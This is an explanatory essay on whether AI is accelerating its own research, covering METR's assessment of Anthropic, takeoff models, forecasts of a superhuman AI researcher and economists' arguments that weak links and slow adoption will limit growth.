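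How far software is from its limits matters because returns above one make progress accelerate only until those limits are reached. In an illustration the paper borrows, a million-fold gain in software turns 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, into 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. If the limits allow only a hundredfold gain, the loop ends much earlier, and further progress has to wait for better chips or more of them. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in its specific numbers.

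### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop in 2026. They call it self-sustaining if progress would speed up without more people or chips, which requires the product of three numbers to exceed one. The first is the returns to research, which they take to be about 1, since algorithms and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve, which they put at 6.5 in units based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks.

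The loop is then self-sustaining if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made researchers four times as productive by the end of that period. If that is right and AI had no effect on productivity at the start, each point added about 9 percent, which is below the 15 percent needed. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point was probably lower.

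This is evidence that the loop was too weak to speed up by itself over that period, but the 9 percent figure is an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, in which case the latest point adds more than 9 percent. Even below 15 percent, AI can improve very quickly while companies keep adding chips and staff, even if it would slow down without them.

They also describe ways an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose two parts of the training process each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing power that part needs to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some methods also have a built-in limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. With limits like these, progress would speed up briefly rather than keep accelerating.

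The loop could also make AI far better at work that is easy to check, such as optimising algorithms, while improving it slowly at tasks for which good training data is scarce. This would look like a fast takeoff on a chart of research benchmarks, but AI that beats people at nearly everything could still be a long way off.

### More researchers or better ones

All of these calculations depend on how AI labour combines. In the simple equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks.

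AI's efficiency and capability both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the tasks that AI cannot, and those tasks come to limit everything else. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and total AI labour does not grow.

Tadepalli's formula shows how tight the first limit is. If AI does half of the tasks instantly and at no cost, research runs at most about six times as fast as it did with people alone, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well progress on some tasks can make up for slow progress on others. When AI does 90 percent of the tasks, the ceiling rises to about 370 times, so automating the last few tasks can matter more than automating all the earlier ones. If fast tasks cannot make up for slow ones at all, the ceilings are only two and ten times.

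Tadepalli estimates how fast capability is growing from AI's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes successfully in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Combined with the lengths of the tasks in the test, the time horizon data suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. This implies returns of 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of one. The returns for efficiency are only 1.07, because AI software efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold.

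When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the published evidence, both returns exceeded one in 49 percent of 200,000 trials. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The outcome depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. No trial in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth did.

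This result is compatible with the finding that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in 2026, because Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI was helping at the time, while Tadepalli projected past trends forward, assuming they would continue as AI took over more of the work. But Tadepalli's model covers only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips needed for experiments and for training new models, which may be the harder constraint.

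### Whether chips would stop the loop

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the extreme assumption that the pace of algorithmic progress depends only on the computing power available for experiments. Extra researchers, human or AI, would then not speed it up. From this assumption and the steady past growth of both computing power and time horizons, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of the time horizon.

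OpenAI projects that spending on computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under this rule, that slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Delays like these could stretch a takeoff from a few years to a decade.

To check the rule, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms, so their abilities differ mostly because of computing power. Time horizons rose fairly regularly with computing power, levelling off somewhat at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it does not test the assumption that matters most for the loop, that more research labour could not produce better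 algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption rules out a self-sustaining software loop from the start.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. If a new method gets the same information with half the computing power, the company can run 200 experiments on the same chips and find the next efficiency gain sooner.

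This reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If new methods show their value only at full scale, each experiment needs as many chips as before, and the company can again run only 100 a month. AI could then speed up research only by choosing better experiments, which is why taste has such a large role in the AI Futures Model.

Cunningham and colleagues cite some research finding that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case they consider, better algorithms stop helping once there isn't enough computing power to use them. But they also suggest that the pattern may exist because companies expected to have more chips each year, and so had little reason to look for methods that work well without more chips. If the supply stopped growing, researchers might look for such methods and find them.

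Past data cannot easily separate these explanations, and attempts to estimate how well research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare the results. Until someone does this, a shortage of chips is a good reason to expect a slower loop than in the simplest models, but not to rule the loop out. The AI Futures Model limits the computing power available for experiments, and more than a third of its runs still accelerate.

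### What a ten- to twenty-year loop would need

In the worked example, a takeoff of ten to twenty years requires returns to research between about 0.83 and 0.73, if *a* is 1. These values are below most of the central estimates but within most of the ranges. The takeoff could also last that long with returns of exactly one if each doubling took one to two years instead of six months, or if superintelligence were 20 to 40 doublings away instead of ten. Forty doublings would be about a trillionfold improvement, which existing chips may not allow.

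Returns clearly above one make a long loop much harder to get. If *a* − *b* is 0.2, all the doublings together take less than four years, so adding more cannot stretch the loop to a decade. For the first ten doublings to take a decade, the first would have to take 21 months. That would be surprisingly slow, given that algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year with mostly human researchers.

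For a takeoff to last long, growth in computing power would also have to slow. The amount used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At fourfold a year, effective compute would double ten times in five years even if software stopped improving. A long takeoff therefore requires both weak feedback in software and a limit on chips, electricity or money. Such limits are plausible. In the United States, local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But if AI becomes more valuable by speeding up its own improvement, companies will also have more money and more reason to build elsewhere.

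## What measurements showed by late 2026

In mid-2026 it was still reasonable to expect weak feedback from software, because reports from Anthropic's staff suggested that the loop could not yet speed up by itself. Evidence from the following months made that expectation harder to defend. The best evidence comes from inside AI companies, where researchers use new models before their public release, so outsiders can check only part of it.

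### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. It saw the scores of unreleased models but did not test those models itself.

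Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. From October 2025 on, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a stretch before late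 2025, which may make the later rate look more impressive than it is.

Adding models from all other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed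 their work.

Readers therefore have to trust METR on the points that matter most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected the result, which is one reason to give METR's judgement some weight. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected much less, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

Even people with access to the private data found it hard to tell how far the automation of AI research had gone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the report, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, as Brinsa recounts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's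 July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the first warning of a takeoff is a threshold like this one, society may not learn that it has been crossed until some months later.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the explanation. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

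Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments (as distinct from training), since they cannot otherwise find out which of their additional ideas work. In Tadepalli's formula, the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experiment compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles the pace, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46 percent. Counting the extra chips this way brings AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration below 50 percent.

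The distinction between AI's contribution and that of the extra chips matters for the length of a takeoff, because an acceleration that depends on extra chips will slow when the supply of chips does. This is true even if one credits AI with the whole gain because Anthropic would not have needed the extra chips without it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be for overall AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI's abilities grow through better software and more training compute, and only software progress has sped up. If software and compute had contributed equally before, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. If software had contributed two-thirds, its progress would have to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra uses a range of two to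 three to allow for doubt about AI's share.

Research labour has to increase by more than the speed-up in software progress, because experiments also need computing power. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates that researchers would need to be sped up perhaps tenfold, as if each had ten days for every day that passed outside the company.

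Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, saying on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew along with labour, the two estimates support each other less than they seem to. Tripling both inputs in Tadepalli's formula triples software progress, so a threefold gain in labour would have been enough.

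This disagreement also affects what the assessment implies about an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but became only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The part of the loop that had surprised him most was how much research labour each gain in ability brought. He also thought that a doubling of the pace ruled out the strongest bottleneck views, on which faster researchers achieve little unless computing power speeds up too. But the doubling doesn't rule out those views if experiment compute had also accelerated.

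Davidson still thought it plausible that a shortage of computing power would slow the loop later. Some new methods may also work only at a larger scale, which would make better software depend on bigger training runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

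### One step up or a steepening curve

A doubled pace could be the beginning of an explosion, or progress could continue steadily at the new rate. A single unusually good model could also make the pace look doubled when it isn't. Mowshowitz notes that the scores of the unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which is evidence against this last explanation. The released models alone could be read as showing that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

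The measurements do not show that the trend line is still getting steeper. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) responded to the METR assessment with a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments kept since 2024. In mid-to-late 2024, the best scores across the industry began to rise about twice as fast. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI, which had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before they answer. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once. OpenAI's progress was roughly a straight line after its change, and Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later.

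Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first half of this account. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together is also consistent with this account, since other companies would have sped up before October 2025. But METR had internal evidence about where the gains came from, which outsiders cannot weigh against the simpler explanation, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

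If nostalgebraist is right, the feedback loop may still be weak, but the faster pace shortens a takeoff anyway. At twice the old pace, progress that would have taken ten years takes five.

### Time horizons and research judgement

METR's tests show fast progress across many companies' models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The best public models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and later reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

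AI models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, works best when a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

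These results bear directly on research taste, which the AI Futures Model depends on heavily. Some parts of research taste may be easier for AI than others. Someone experimenting on a set problem finds out fairly soon whether an experiment helped, but someone designing an evaluation has to decide which question is worth asking. AI may therefore become very good at running a research programme while people are still better at choosing one.

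### Evidence from everyday research

Inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter research tasks than its benchmark scores predict, according to company data analysed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). At an 80 percent success rate, the predicted task length is 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks predict a task length of 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios put the real length at about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

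The required success rate explains part of the gap. OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That suggests a horizon of very roughly two hours at 50 percent success. METR's 27-hour figure uses the same success rate, so the gap shrinks from more than a hundredfold to more than tenfold, although the two figures cover different models and tasks.

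Naam also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If 15 percent are, an AI has to complete 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall, which could make its horizon look very short. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies that Anthropic should settle the matter by publishing comparable data.

Unreliable agents can still speed up research considerably. A researcher who gives an agent five tasks and discards the two that fail can still get more done that day than without the agent. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI found that its own researchers were writing more code and running more experiments with the help of agents, while people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. The company did not expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as code output and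 the number of experiments.

So Naam's figures are compatible with METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. They are stronger evidence against forecasts of full automation, in which nobody is left to catch the failures. If the 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work stayed constant, it would only cause a delay of about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, would predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a trend.

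### Forecasts after the METR assessment

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later, then earlier again. *AI 2027*, from April 2025, described an intelligence explosion in 2027. By August 2026 even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, after the METR assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The dates are not strictly comparable, because a scenario describes one possible course of events and a forecast gives probabilities, but the forecasters themselves presented the update as a return to 2027.

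Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters estimated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Crediting AI with 80 percent of the increase in a 1.9-fold speed-up gives about the same number. This estimate put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been under 4 percent in Kokotajlo's version of their model, and even lower in the other forecasters' versions.

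Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of projecting the new data forward.

| Method | Expected arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
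| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in productivity that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. All of them rely largely on data from the past year at one company, and two use estimates by its staff. The earliest date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, and it moves later if those runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. The forecasters had not worked out why their model had been so wrong. If Tadepalli is right and AI's share is nearer 45 percent, AI contributed only about a 1.4-fold gain to a 1.9-fold speed-up, and the model's error would be smaller.

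The shift in these forecasts is still significant because it does not depend entirely on the loop getting stronger. According to Lifland and colleagues, even if automation did not accelerate progress any further, progress at the recent rate would probably produce a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

### What each side expects by the end of 2028

The AI Futures forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually everything will arrive before 2028. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which each speed-up leads to a larger one, reaches superintelligence within a year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Davidson thinks the feedback loop may or may not accelerate once AI research is fully automated. Even if it doesn't, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast,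 which he thinks is already too fast for society to handle.

If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores will keep rising at about their present rate, without the pace doubling again. Naam thinks imminent superintelligence is much less likely than the extrapolations imply. The internal data he relies on suggest that AI will handle longer research tasks each year but still need people to check the work.

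These expectations should soon diverge. If METR's trend continues, public models will complete software tasks of about 270 hours by November 2027 and 2,700 hours, more than a person's full working year, by November 2028. If Naam is right, the tasks that models complete inside the companies will remain far shorter. If the loop is strengthening, the scores of unreleased models will rise faster in 2027 than in 2026, but the public will know this only if the companies publish the scores.

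## Why the economy may change more slowly than AI

Even if AI improves as fast as the shortest forecasts imply, its effects on the economy could take decades. Some economists expect this even though they accept that AI will soon do most cognitive work better than people. If they are right, a capability takeoff of a year or two could start an impact takeoff that lasts thirty years. Their two main reasons are that work AI cannot do limits the output of everything that depends on that work, and that people are slow to put even a finished technology to use.

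### Weak links

Suppose a restaurant has five cooks and five waiters, who together serve 50 meals an evening. A machine then does all the cooking for free. If the cooks become waiters, the restaurant can serve 100 meals, and improving the machine further won't raise that number. If the cooks leave instead, the restaurant still serves 50.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy. If half of all spending goes on tasks that only people can do, and neither half can replace the other, making the rest free at most doubles output. Economists call the remaining human tasks weak links. They also call the idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

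In practice, tasks can replace one another to some extent. Diners may put up with slow service if the food is excellent and cheap. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. At zero, more of one task never makes up for less of another. Between zero and one, every task is still essential, but plenty of one partly makes up for a shortage of another. The table shows how output, starting from 1, changes when half of all tasks become free.

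| Elasticity of substitution | Output if the freed workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The economist Charles Jones has done the most to apply this idea to AI. In one of his illustrative calculations, AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). An elasticity of substitution of 0.2 gives the same figure if the freed workers stay idle. If they all moved to work that still needed people, output would more than double. Weak links therefore limit growth much more when workers cannot change jobs easily.

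The main historical example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) is the computer. Jones notes that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a talk in May 2026, Jones estimated that unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of its output.

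Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. Jones suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI could also keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer, though Jones thinks it could well raise growth.

Weak links delay growth more than they limit it in the long run. With an elasticity of 0.2 and workers who can move freely between tasks, output rises 2.4-fold when half of all tasks cost nothing, 18-fold when 90 percent do and more than 300-fold when 99 percent do. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, as in Tadepalli's calculation for AI research.

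How soon the economy reaches those last tasks is harder to say. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that 87 percent of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Better machines doing the same tasks add little, because the tasks left to humans soon limit output. The estimate depends on knowing which tasks firms automated and when, and for this the economists relied on answers from ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

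Jones and Tonetti then projected their model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth keeps accelerating until income becomes infinite around 2060, so something outside the model would have to stop the acceleration. The results are still changing. In the January 2026 version of the paper, output was only 4 percent above trend by 2040, a figure that critics continued to quote.

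Even the faster projection may be too slow. It has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes and that growth will be at least 30 percent by then. Growth of 13 percent would already be far outside modern experience, so even a model built to show how weak links limit explosive growth allows the economy to change enormously within about fifteen years.

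### Diffusion lags

Weak links would limit output even if everyone adopted AI tomorrow, and adoption also takes time. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and cities. Jones estimates that computers also took about fifty years to change the economy. Factory owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit.

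A new technology can increase the use of what it will later replace. The newsletter Roots of Progress recounts that railways needed horses to carry goods to and from the station, and that an American agricultural census of 1860 reported an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Something similar has happened to radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and AI that helps with it makes the others more valuable. Roots of Progress predicts that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies but still take decades.

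The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their general account of AI, "AI as Normal Technology", on lags like these. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and social norms change to make good use of them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does not speed up the whole process by the same amount.

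In slides for a talk, Narayanan gives an estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. He also argues that slow adoption holds back AI's abilities, because AI has exhausted what it can learn from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades to develop partly because they had to learn on real roads.

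This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Models have kept improving rapidly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and the AI can practise without customers. The step may still hold for work such as nursing or managing a building site. The rest of the thesis does not depend on AI improving slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor warned on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, that readers who came to agree with them after a disappointing model release might have misunderstood their view.

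### Evidence from software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone, so weak links should already be visible in their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

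The gains from AI coding tools shrank at each step towards a finished product. Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent. Someone still has to review the code, decide whether it is good enough and prepare it for users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other.

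Consumers were another limit. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the study examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months rose in none of them. Either many of the additional apps were poor, or people need more time to find the good ones.

The comparison is not a randomised experiment, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may have helped more. The gap between code written and software released can also change. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, compared with 30 percent for all three kinds of tool together, and future agents may take over more of the reviewing. Still, if a 17-fold rise in code leads to only a 30 percent rise in releases in an industry unusually well suited to AI, high scores on coding benchmarks are a poor guide to economic growth.

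### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to yearly doublings of output. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists a 2023 McKinsey Global Institute estimate that generative AI would add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and another from that year, by three economists, that AI would add 2.8 points. Some people at AI companies expect far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and one of the company's researchers has advised people to expect output to double repeatedly in the 2030s.

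In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) argue against these higher figures, though they accept what technologists say about AI's abilities and think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. They call growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. Even 4.7 percent a year would double output in 15 years, while 16.6 percent would raise it tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Doubling output in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year, far above their baseline.

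Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory permits an explosion, because machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits growth. They argue that it would require five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on land, personal services and other things that stay scarce.
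- Someone can afford to buy the additional output, and firms invest enough to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

If each had an independent 80 percent chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time. But they are not independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere, and faster automation would give firms more reason to invest. So although an explosion requires all five, it doesn't follow that one is extremely unlikely. Moll and Imas stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They have bet that growth in US output per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. That bet is safer than their main claim, because they would win it even if growth reached 14 percent.

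### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute, models what different rates of AI progress and adoption would mean for the US economy. It describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario, but does not say how likely each one is. Without AI, the model has growth of 2 percent, unemployment of 3.8 percent and 60 percent of income going to labour.

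| In 2030 (percent) | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35 | 57 | about 120 |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| Output above the path without AI | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
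| Labour's share of income | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Unemployment | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* compares AI's effect in its modest scenario to that of the internet. In the substantial scenario, the effect is larger than that of the internet or the railways. The extreme scenario has no precedent and probably requires AI that improves itself.

The scenarios differ about as much in adoption as in capability. The overall rise in productivity depends on the share of tasks AI can affect, multiplied by how much people use it for those tasks and by the gain each time. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share of tasks rises 2.5-fold and use rises threefold. If AI became as capable as in the extreme scenario but people adopted it only as much as in the modest one, the combined effect would be a third of that in the extreme scenario. Growth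 would then probably stay in single digits. Korinek told a reporter that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

Weak links alone do not rule out double-digit growth. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent even with an elasticity of 0.5, no progress in robotics and almost no help from faster science. But adoption has to be extraordinarily fast. By the paper's estimates, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. The scenario has that share rising to 30 percent by 2030, about a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Growth is high partly because so much work moves to AI at once, and it would slow again unless AI kept taking over more work.

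The small economic effects so far fit all three scenarios, since the scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027. The Institute also surveyed 10,980 American adults and put their answers into the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth in 2030, close to the substantial scenario and slightly above Moll and Imas's baseline.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median forecast in every group was economic growth of 2.5 percent a year. Economists expected growth of only 3.5 percent even in a scenario where, by 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability.

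Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement over long-run effects was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) gives weak links as the main reason for the wider split between economists and AI companies. More evidence about AI's abilities will not settle the disagreement, because someone can accept all of METR's measurements and still expect 3.5 percent growth.

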